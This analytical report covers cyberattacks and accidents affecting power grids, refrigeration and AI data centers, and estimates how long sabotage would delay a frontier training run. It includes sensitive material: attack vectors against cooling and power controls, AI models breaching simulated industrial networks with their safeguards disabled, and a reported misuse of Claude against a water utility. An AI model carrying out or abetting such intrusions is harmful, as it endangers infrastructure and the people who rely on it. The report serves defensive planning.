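On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US Department of Homeland Security. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports 250,000 people but wrongly calls the attack Stuxnet, the earlier malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

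Engineers restored the supply by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The intruders had also erased data on the companies' computers and damaged the equipment that linked the substations to the control rooms, so remote control took much longer to restore than electricity. According to the American alert, the intruders also reportedly scheduled disconnections for some of the companies' own uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), a type of equipment that data centers also depend on.

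A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time malware opened the breakers at a single transmission substation, and staff again closed them manually. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argues in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019) that the attackers hoped to do lasting damage. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which would have left equipment unprotected when engineers restored the power. If Slowik is right, the blackout was short because that part of the attack failed.

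### Poland's energy sites in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, ten years after the first attack in Ukraine, attackers struck several energy sites in Poland during snow and freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, concludes that the attackers' only aim was destruction and compares the attacks to arson.

At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the equipment grid companies use to monitor and control the sites remotely. In two cases they also disabled protective relays. The farms kept generating, and CERT Polska calculates that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped. At a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers, the attackers tried to erase the company's data, but security software blocked them. Suspicious activity there had begun months earlier.

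The attack with the clearest physical effect was on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers reached the plant from a wind farm through a private mobile network that a grid company ran for its own equipment. At about 7 a.m. they stopped several controllers and set passwords to lock the staff out. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down.

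The staff began recovery at about 7:30 by resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading backup copies of the control programs. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10, so they could still reach the systems the staff were repairing. Even so, the outage was short and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

The plant first blamed a contractor, because maintenance was under way that morning, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the others, but needed more than three months to establish what had happened. Resetting the controllers had erased their logs. An AI data center's operator could make the same mistake, especially if the cooling failed while a supplier was working on it. The lack of public cases is therefore weaker evidence that no such attacks have happened than it would be for drone strikes,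 which are hard to mistake for maintenance errors.

According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group. A government considering retaliation would face the same uncertainty about who was responsible as it would after a physical attack by proxies.

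### French supermarkets in October 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers reached the controllers that let contractors monitor supermarket refrigerators over the internet. They started long defrosting cycles, which heated refrigerators and freezers to about 50°C for around six hours, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers hit French supermarkets in attack disabling fridges*. The attack affected about 700 stores. Tellier thought it was simple enough for a 15-year-old to carry out.

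One store in Normandy had its equipment running again later the same day. Its manager threw out €3,000 worth of food and expected restocking to take almost a week, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Two stores in Alsace lost a combined €270,000 worth of goods. Full recovery took longer because technicians had to inspect and restore the systems store by store.

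Heat also set off a sprinkler system near Bordeaux. The manager there believed the attack had begun at about 11 p.m., but nobody noticed until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded (ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*). The sprinklers worked as designed but added water damage to the spoiled food. Paris prosecutors said the attack had also caused fires (Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026)).

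Danfoss, a Danish company that made some of the controllers, said most of the affected models were so old that it no longer issued updates for them. Researchers at the security company Claroty had shown in August that someone who took over one type of Danfoss controller could stop the cooling while the display showed normal temperatures. A scan on 19 August still found 3,726 of those controllers open to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. Similar incidents followed in at least nine European countries in November, according to Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets*. Investigators had not publicly established exactly how the attackers got in.

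A data center's chillers are also refrigeration machines, and many have remote monitoring. The effects of an attack would be harder to hide there, because every server measures its own temperature and staff could check a false chiller reading against those measurements. But they would have far less time to react. If a rack draws 100 kilowatts and its 50 liters of water-based coolant can no longer release heat outside, the coolant would warm by about half a degree Celsius a second, or 20°C in roughly 40 seconds.

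### Warnings about state intruders and exposed equipment

American agencies believe that some states have already gained access to infrastructure so that they can disrupt it later. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had entered the IT networks of energy, water, transport and communications organizations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. Its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, so the agencies judged that it was preparing to move into operational technology (OT) during a crisis or war. China denies this.

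The warning concerns utilities more than data centers, but an intruder could black out an AI campus by attacking its electricity supplier.

More recent attacks show that some groups are willing to use such access. In July 2026 suspected Iranian hackers targeted water facilities in at least seven American states and impaired operations at some of them, according to The Straits Times. In August Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers were increasingly trying to cause physical disruption.

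Data center equipment has some of the same weaknesses as the French refrigerators. In January 2022 the security company Cyble reported finding more than 20,000 data center management systems open to the internet, including some for cooling and backup power. Two months later CISA and the US Department of Energy warned that attackers were getting into internet-connected UPS units, often because the owners had never changed the factory passwords. In 2023 researchers at the security company Trellix announced nine flaws in two products for managing data center power. The manufacturers had already fixed the flaws.

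These findings are several years old and are weak evidence about the largest AI sites. In a count of exposed systems, a server cupboard in a dentist's office counts as much as a 25 MW hall. A company that spends billions on a campus can also afford to keep its controls off the public internet, although the Polish plant's controller had not been on it either.

### Attacks through heat and power load

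A customer in a shared data center might be able to disrupt it without breaking into any controls. Many operators sell more power than their equipment can deliver, because customers rarely all need their full share at the same time. Suppose a building can supply 1,000 kilowatts and its operator has sold 1,200. The honest customers rent 1,080 and are using 918. A malicious customer who rents the other 120 could overload the building without exceeding its contract by raising its load from 20 to 120 kilowatts, which would bring the total to 1,038.

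*Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) models how well such an attacker could time an overload in a shared data center. The attacker used the heat from its neighbors' servers to estimate how hard they were working. In experiments based on recorded workloads, it caught about half of the periods when an overload was possible. *Heat Behind the Meter* (Shao, Islam and Ren, 2021) considers batteries hidden inside servers. When these batteries discharge, they add heat that the customer's electricity meter does not register, so limiting metered power alone would not protect the cooling system.

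The simulated attacks depend on the operator having sold more capacity than it has and responding slowly. An operator with spare capacity, or one that cuts off a customer as soon as the total load gets too high, would leave the attacker few opportunities. An overload also doesn't cause a blackout immediately, since breakers tolerate small excesses for a while and a second power supply may take over. The threat is greatest in small, crowded buildings with several tenants. A large training campus usually has only one tenant, so no other tenant could carry out the attack.

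A single tenant can still put heavy stress on the power system by accident, because the processors in a training run pause together to exchange results. If 100,000 of them each used 500 watts less during the pause, demand would fall by 50 MW almost at once and then jump back. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and elsewhere, warns that swings at certain frequencies could damage equipment on the grid.

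The team tested remedies for the power swings on real hardware and in Microsoft's power simulator. Software can give idle processors extra work, the processors can limit how quickly their power changes, or batteries can absorb the swings. Extra work keeps the load steady but wastes electricity, while batteries add cost. The study is about unintended swings, so it doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do. An intruder who controlled a training job might be able to make the swings worse, but would probably find it easier to stop the job.

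The grid is also vulnerable if many data centers disconnect at once, as they did by accident in Virginia in July 2026. To repeat that, an attacker would have to make several sites disconnect at nearly the same time.

### AI models on simulated industrial networks

The intruders in Ukraine and Poland needed skill and time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can do similar work on "cyber ranges", simulated networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. Its "Cooling Tower" range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

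In April 2026 no model could finish the Cooling Tower range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of the network, so its failure revealed little about how it would handle industrial equipment, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not finish either (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). That appears to be the latest published result.

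Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At a rate of 30%, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries, assuming nobody notices the failures. AISI's ranges were small, had no active defenders and gave the model access to the network at the start. The tests also didn't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

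On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for "Zero Energy", which simulates a better-protected IT network at a company doing sensitive commercial research. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

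Despite its name, the range tests no power equipment. It had automated protection but no security staff, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, the result is relevant to industrial attacks because Mythos Preview had failed in the IT part of Cooling Tower in April. If models can now get through better-protected office networks, data centers have more reason not to rely on those networks to protect their pumps and breakers.

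Evidence about the industrial stage is weaker. The security company Frenos ran 16,980 tests on 10 models and found that the best three produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, did so in 36.2%. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* notes that the models were given the information they needed and sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In January, attackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility and found its monitoring interfaces but failed to reach the controls.

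Defenders may not have long before such abilities spread. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months. Developers can block someone who uses a closed model to attack a power plant, but they can't block someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

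### Defenses and safe shutdown

No single measure covers every kind of attack, and most have a cost or leave a gap.

| Risk | Defense | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder moves from office computers to the controls | Separate networks with few permitted connections | A forgotten mobile link can bypass the separation |
| An intruder uses a supplier's remote access | Staff open the connection for one job, require a second proof of identity and then close it | The supplier's own software may carry the intrusion |
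| False commands stop pumps or open breakers | Manual override and offline copies of control programs | Staff may not act quickly enough |
| Servers or coolant overheat | Temperature cut-outs independent of the building management system | Work stops |
| A tenant overloads shared power or cooling | Automatic limits on each tenant's load and heat | The operator can sell less capacity |
| Training causes large power swings | Limits on how quickly the load changes, with batteries to absorb the rest | Extra cost and wasted energy |

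Network separation has to include connections that look private. After the Polish attack, CERT Polska advised that companies with no say in how a private mobile network is set up should trust it no more than the internet and let through only the traffic they need. The one-way links that RAND recommends for protecting model weights could also let temperature readings leave a control network without letting commands in. A supplier could still see a fault but would have to send someone to fix it.

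The NCSC advises organizations to fix known software flaws within hours, which is rarely possible for a chiller controller that needs a site visit or a planned stoppage. It also advises them to replace or take offline any internet-facing system they can't update, scan or monitor, which is more practical here. That would have protected many of the French stores, but technicians would have had to visit more often.

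Manual control worked in Ukraine because a substation can be left for an hour or two until an engineer arrives. A liquid-cooled AI hall can't be left that long, so it needs a device that automatically stops the servers when the coolant gets too hot or stops flowing. The device should have its own sensor and its own way of cutting the load. If it took its readings from the building management system, an intruder could feed false readings to both at once. It should also keep the coolant pumps running for as long as possible, because the chips stay hot for a short time after they stop working.

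Suppose such a device shuts down a 25 MW hall for 12 hours. At the rates Crusoe's chief executive gives, the operator would lose $0.5–1 million in revenue. The shutdown would set back a training run with a recent checkpoint by little more than 12 hours. If overheating also ruined 1% of the hall by value, replacing it would cost about $15 million, and the operator would have to wait for the new parts.

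False alarms reduce the benefit of a cut-out. One 12-hour shutdown a month would cost $6–12 million a year, nearly as much as the damage in this example, so an operator would be tempted to raise the temperature limit or bypass the device. Requiring two or three sensors to agree would reduce false alarms. An intruder could still trigger shutdowns on purpose, and no cut-out would detect someone who covertly tampered with training without touching the cooling.

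After a shutdown, the operator has to decide whether to restart without knowing how the intruder got in. The Polish plant resumed work within hours, but the investigation took months. An AI campus in the same position could disconnect its control network from all outside networks, reload trusted copies of the control programs and post engineers beside the pumps and breakers. That would take more staff than usual, but model training could resume during the investigation.

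## Accidental fires, cooling failures and power losses

Accidents break much of the same equipment as attacks, and the public usually learns more about them because the operator isn't hiding the damage from an enemy. State auditors in South Korea published their findings on a fire at a government data center, and the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid published its own on a group of Virginia data centers that suddenly stopped drawing power. Less is known about a cooling failure near Chicago that halted trading on a large exchange, because the incident report, which Bloomberg has seen, is confidential. None of these accidents is known to have interrupted a frontier training run, but in each case equipment that should have failed separately failed or disconnected together.

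### The battery fire in Daejeon

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a fifth-floor server room at the Daejeon center of the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs computers for South Korea's ministries. All 709 government systems there stopped, according to the official account by the national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026).

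The fire started during work meant to make the center safer. When the center opened in 2005, it had a separate battery room in the basement, but from 2012 NIRS put batteries in the server rooms. A fire at a private data center in 2022 alerted managers to the danger, and contractors were moving the batteries back to the basement when one ignited. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the auditors found that a contractor had illegally subcontracted the job to unregistered companies, which dismantled the racks without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends. 김 (2026), in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, reports that they had switched off only one of eight breakers.

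The fire destroyed 96 systems, about one in seven. The rest stopped because they were in the same building. Staff cut power to the burning room almost three hours after the fire began and shut down everything else overnight. They had to restore cooling on the lower floors, then the network and security equipment, before they could begin restarting systems on the evening of 28 September.

NIRS asked the firefighters not to spray water on the equipment. Its worry about water damage was reasonable, since firefighting water also damaged some of Amazon's Gulf sites. But NIRS's own manual required it to cut the power and hand over waterproof sheets before the firefighters arrived, and it had done neither.

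It had also turned away fire inspectors before the accident because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). An AI developer that restricts entry to protect its model weights could make the same mistake.

### Ninety-five days of recovery

Officials first expected that restoring the destroyed systems would take two to three weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems*. They also undercounted the affected systems at 647, and did not correct the total to 709 until two weeks later. The table combines that first count with the newspaper's reports of 9 October, 17 October, 31 October and 10 November, and the date of full recovery.

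| Date (2025) | Days since the fire | Systems restored | Share of 709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 47 | 7% |
| 9 October | 13 | 193 | 27% |
| 17 October | 21 | 357 | 50% |
| 31 October | 35 | 631 | 89% |
| 10 November | 45 | 689 | 97% |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 | 100% |

The fire destroyed far fewer than half the systems, but half were still down after three weeks, partly because of dust. Crews finished cleaning a neighboring server room on 5 October, eight days after the fire was out, and restored its power six days later. Specialists thought Yandex might need six months to clean its servers, but Yandex had whole sites to deal with.

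Staff also restored systems in the wrong order. The NIRS emergency manual set no target times for recovery, so staff concentrated on the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 systems that most needed early recovery, 12 took more than three weeks to restore.

A standby system in another city could have taken over within hours, but only 54 of the 709 systems had any disaster recovery arrangement, and only seven of those were used. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Staff had to restore backups by hand and wait for new machines. In March 2024, one agency had asked for standby systems for its most important services, but NIRS replied that it could not build them until it had settled its policy.

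The worst loss was G-Drive, an online storage service that gave each official up to 30 gigabytes for work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the room that burned. An interior ministry source quoted by BEST Magazine said that G-Drive was too large to back up. That is a weak excuse, because at an assumed $100 a terabyte, the disks for one copy would have cost about $86,000, though running a second system would have cost more. AI developers also keep very large files, such as checkpoints and training data, and may be tempted to save money by not backing them up.

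NIRS estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, or about $44 million. The auditors' estimate, which included costs to society, was 351.1 billion won, almost six times as much. The government now plans to run duplicates of its 76 most important systems at separate data centers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

### The cooling failure near Chicago

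On 28 November 2025, a cooling failure at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading for more than 10 hours at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. The site never lost power. CME runs its markets from the building, which it sold to the data center company CyrusOne in 2016 and now rents.

CyrusOne blamed the outage on staff and contractors who had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Bloomberg's account of the confidential report, republished by Carrier Management (2025), dates the mistake to the day before Thanksgiving, when workers switched the towers to a cold-weather mode. The cooling system became overloaded on Thanksgiving, 27 November.

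Temperatures inside passed 38°C despite the cold outside, according to Fortune (2025). It is unclear how quickly they rose. The mistake came a day before the failure, so the problem may have developed over many hours. In simulations of a total power loss, by contrast, temperatures passed recommended limits within seconds. A slower rise should give staff time to act, but in Aurora their first repairs made the problem worse, and CME said several chillers eventually failed.

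The cooling system had two spare units ("N+2"), according to the headline of *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025). Spare chillers help when one or two break down independently. But chillers of this kind pass their heat to cooling towers, so spares don't help if the towers can't get rid of it. This would explain why the spares did not prevent the outage, though the exact sequence of failures is not public.

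CyrusOne's engineers restarted several chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment, according to Finance Magnates' *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’*. The company later added more redundancy to the cooling system (Insurance Journal, 2025). Industry executives also blamed the site's age and its lack of automatic controls that could have corrected the workers' mistake, and more chillers alone would not solve either problem.

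CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because the information it had suggested a short outage. Switching would have meant starting a complex recovery plan, and trading could not have continued without a break.

That decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. If moving takes four hours and engineers expect to restore the cooling in two, the exchange should wait. If the engineers still say "two hours" two hours later, waiting again seems quicker than moving. The exchange could repeat this reasoning until it had been closed for ten hours, even though moving at the start would have reopened it after four. An AI developer deciding whether to move a training run after an attack would face the same problem, and its early repair estimates would probably be even less reliable.

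### The data centers that left Virginia's grid together

On 10 July 2024, data centers in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid. Their own protective equipment had switched them to backup power, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid.

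At about 7 p.m. a device that protects a 230,000-volt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, which works when a fault is temporary. This fault was permanent, so there were six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

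Batteries can carry servers through dips that short. But many of the data centers also had a control that switches the site to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three in one minute, and keeps it there until someone reconnects it manually. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

NERC concluded that the event did no serious harm. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and operators had to lower the voltage. But grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, not of so many large customers. NERC warned that the danger could grow quickly as more data centers opened. It advised grid companies to study how much demand they could lose in a single fault, account for this when setting automatic switches, and agree with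 large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

The July 2026 event confirmed that warning. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, the grid's voltage rose when the first data centers disconnected, which caused others using 1,099 MW to disconnect too. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, more than double the loss in 2024. Six days before the event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such customers. The first are due by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect rules on staying connected during voltage dips until 2027.

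A single AI campus drawing 1,000 MW would equal two-thirds of the 2024 loss. If the campus had no generators and used the same control that counts voltage dips, three brief dips could also stop its training run, even though the grid could still supply it.

### Why spare equipment fails together

Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one event disables several units that are supposed to fail independently. It limits the protection that spare equipment can provide.

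Suppose a hall needs four chillers and has six, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, three or more will fail on the same day, causing the hall to overheat, about once in 51,000 days. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a fault that stops all six, the hall will overheat about once in 1,000 days. A seventh chiller would reduce the daily risk from independent failures to about one in three million, but the hall would still overheat about once in 1,000 days because the shared fault would stop the seventh chiller too.

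A single fire can destroy both a backup and its original if they are in the same room. Auditors in South Korea found that 237 of 690 backups were stored this way, according to 김. Only one server room burned down, so most of those copies probably survived, but a larger fire could have destroyed many of them.

Separate pieces of equipment can also depend on the same control or power supply. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, a fault in one UPS shut down every chiller and water pump, although the laboratory had three sets. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) list the reason as still undetermined. In Virginia, separate data centers responded in the same way to the same voltage dips because they had similar settings, with no need for a common control system.

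A human decision can defeat several safeguards at once. More servers at Daejeon would not have made NIRS's services much safer, because a single policy delay had held up standby systems elsewhere. CME had a second site but did not switch to it while managers believed that the first would soon recover.

### What accidents cannot show about attacks

Accidents can make a new AI campus seem more fragile than it would be. The Aurora site was about two decades old, and NIRS rented an aging building that the government now plans to leave by 2030. Better controls might have prevented the overheating at Aurora, and better contractors might have prevented the NIRS fire. The Virginia case is harder to blame on neglect, because the protective equipment worked as its owners had set it to.

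In other ways, accidents understate what an attacker could do. CME's outage happened to fall on the day after Thanksgiving, but a saboteur could choose a time when a delay would do a developer more harm, such as the last weeks of a training run. Accident statistics are also a poor guide to how often attacks will happen, since that depends on politics as well as equipment.

Unlike an accidental fire, an attack can be repeated to disrupt repairs. In Daejeon, crews restored cooling on the lower floors less than 12 hours after the fire was out. If the fire had been an attack, a second strike could have undone that work or kept the crews away, as air-raid alerts do in Ukraine.

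Most accidents also leave the operator's other sites intact. NIRS finished its recovery by moving 16 systems to its center in Daegu, and CME could have reopened from New York if it had accepted the disruption of moving. An attacker able to hit the second site as well could have prevented either move.

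## How long an attack would delay a frontier training run

No publicly known attack has interrupted a frontier training run, so the delay can only be estimated by calculation. Delay here means how much later a developer reaches a given result because of the attack. This delay can be much shorter than the time a damaged site stays closed, because the developer may be able to continue the work elsewhere.

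### A model of the delay to one run

Suppose an attack stops a run that needed another *w* days at full speed. The developer goes back to its last checkpoint, losing *L* days of work, so it has *w* + *L* days of full-speed work left. It takes *R* days to restart on other machines, which provide a fraction *s* of the original speed. The developer restores full speed *D* days after the attack by repairing the site or finding an equivalent one.

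Between the restart and day *D*, the developer gets through *s*(*D* − *R*) days' worth of work. If that is at least *w* + *L*, the run finishes before full speed returns. It ends *R* + (*w* + *L*)/*s* days after the attack instead of *w* days after it, so:

delay = *R* + (*w* + *L*)/*s* − *w*

Otherwise some work remains on day *D*, and the developer finishes it at full speed. The delay is then:

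delay = *L* + (1 − *s*)*D* + *sR*

Suppose an attack hits a training run with 50 days left. The last checkpoint is so recent that *L* is close to zero, restarting takes 7 days, and full speed returns 180 days after the attack. If the run restarts at half speed, the remaining work takes 100 days, so the run ends on day 107 instead of day 50, a delay of 57 days. If it restarts at a tenth of the original speed, the developer completes only about 17 days' worth of work before full speed returns, and the delay is about 163 days.

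These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any real run. The table shows the delay in days for different values of *s* and *D*, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Share of original speed available | Full speed back after 90 days | After 180 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 49 | 57 | 57 |
| 25% | 69 | 137 | 157 |
| 10% | 82 | 163 | 329 |

The delay depends most on how much of its training speed the developer can keep by using other data centers. A developer that keeps 80% of its speed loses about 20 days however long the repairs take, while one that keeps 10% is delayed for most of the repair period. Doubling the restart time to two weeks adds only seven days for a developer that keeps half its speed, and less than one day for one that keeps a tenth.

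Losing the checkpoints could matter even more. Suppose an attack destroys the data center with 10 days left in a 100-day run, and the developer can resume elsewhere at half speed. The delay is 17 days if a recent checkpoint survives, but about 184 days if the only checkpoints were in the building and the developer has to start again. An attack near the end of a run is therefore among the least effective if the developer has kept a copy elsewhere, and among the most effective if it hasn't.

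In the model, training returns to full speed all at once. A real operator would probably reopen one hall at a time, which would shorten the delay for a developer with little computing power elsewhere.

### What ordinary failures show about restarting

Some recent training runs have been more reliable than Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, so the newer rate was roughly 40% lower. The newer job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. The Chinese company ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

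Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link in a 100,000-GPU cluster lasted five years on average, the first failure would come within half an hour. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at that scale at 18 minutes. A conventional restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 44% of the time for training.

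To limit disruption from GPU failures, Meta divided the run among 10 to 20 replicas, each a full copy of the model that trains on part of the data. When a GPU fails, its replica stops and the others continue. In a test with about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80%.

The same design might help after an attack, because Meta spreads the replicas over several nearby buildings. If five buildings shared the work equally and one burned down, the run could in principle continue at 80% of its speed. With no time lost in moving the run, one with 50 days left would finish about 12 days late. But the team tested the design against failed machines, not the loss of a building. An attack that cut power to the whole campus would stop every replica.

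Meta's figures support the assumption that little work is lost. The system saves a checkpoint roughly every 33 minutes (100 steps of about 20 seconds each). It writes checkpoints to "remote" storage, though Salpekar and colleagues don't say whether that is in another city or the building next door.

The evidence for the seven-day restart is much weaker. Only two of the 678 interruptions that the team classified on the 32,000-GPU job came from the cooling system. Engineers who have replaced thousands of faulty chips may never have had to move a whole run to another site.

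Copying the checkpoint shouldn't take long. Assuming 15 bytes per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters might need a 30-terabyte checkpoint, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry that in about seven hours. The developer also has to supply the training data, clear other jobs off the machines and, if the chips are of a different make, adapt its software. A developer that has prepared a second site could plausibly resume training in a week, but one that hasn't could need considerably longer.

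### Computing power outside the largest site

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents so that fleets of different chips can be compared. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Anthropic 1.19 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 615,000.

Epoch AI also estimates the capacity of individual sites, which gives a rough idea of how concentrated these fleets were. Anthropic's largest tracked site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 39% of the company's total. SpaceXAI's had 280,000, or 46%. OpenAI's had 370,000, or at most 21%, since it shared the site with Microsoft. The totals are uncertain. Anthropic's could be from 842,000 to 1.72 million, so its largest site could account for 27% to 56%. Epoch also doesn't track every data center.

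Most of the computing power at Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI was therefore outside the largest site, but some of it was serving customers. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between customers and research in 2025. Suppose Anthropic did the same, and lost its largest site while the whole site was being used for one run. The half of its remaining computing power that was doing research could take over the run at about 77% of the original speed, and the 50-day run in the example would finish about 22 days late.

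That estimate is optimistic because the remaining machines were spread across more than one site. If the run had to fit into the next-largest tracked site that Anthropic used, with about 210,000 H100-equivalents, it would run at 45% of its original speed and finish about 69 days late. Many runs would be easier to move because they don't fill the largest site.

A developer could also rent replacement capacity. SpaceX already rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, but a competitor might charge a high price in an emergency, or refuse.

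Growth alone may not make developers less dependent on their largest sites, because those sites have grown about as fast as the developers' total computing power. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

### How long it takes to restore full speed

Chip factories can produce replacements quickly if other customers are willing to wait. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, replacing 470,000 H100-equivalents would take about three weeks of TPU shipments. In practice, a developer would have to wait its turn or persuade another customer to give up its place.

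Buildings take longer to replace. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives 18 to 24 months for building the shell of a very large data center and describes power as an increasingly important constraint. Rebuilding part of an existing site should be faster, unless the site also needs a new main transformer.

The 180 days in the example are reasonable for a badly damaged site but too short for a destroyed one. Amazon's Gulf sites were still offline after more than six months, and the longer estimates for Yandex run to years.

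The developer may not have to wait for repairs, though. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, or doubled about every six months. A developer growing that fast may open an equivalent new site before it can repair the old one.

### The cost to a developer's growth

A destroyed site also leaves the developer with less computing power for everything it does after the interrupted run. Suppose a developer's computing power normally grows by a factor *g* each year and an attack destroys a share *q* of it. If the remainder grows at the same rate, the developer regains its old level after:

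12 × ln(1/(1 − *q*))/ln *g* months

It then stays that many months behind its original path. If *g* is 2.5, losing 20% delays it by about 2.9 months and losing half delays it by about 9 months.

Estimates of annual growth in AI computing range from about 2.5-fold to fourfold, depending on whether they measure capacity or spending. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November it reported that spending on computing was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity because each generation of chips provides more computing per dollar.

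| Yearly growth factor | What has grown at about this rate | Cost of losing 20% | Cost of losing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Computing capacity added worldwide each quarter | 2.9 months | 9.1 months |
| 3 | OpenAI's spending on computing | 2.4 months | 7.6 months |
| 4 | OpenAI's total computing power in 2024 and 2025 | 1.9 months | 6.0 months |

Faster growth shortens the delay because the developer needs less time to replace what it lost. If Anthropic had lost its largest site at the end of 2025, the delay would have been about 4.4 months at a growth factor of 4 and 6.6 months at 2.5.

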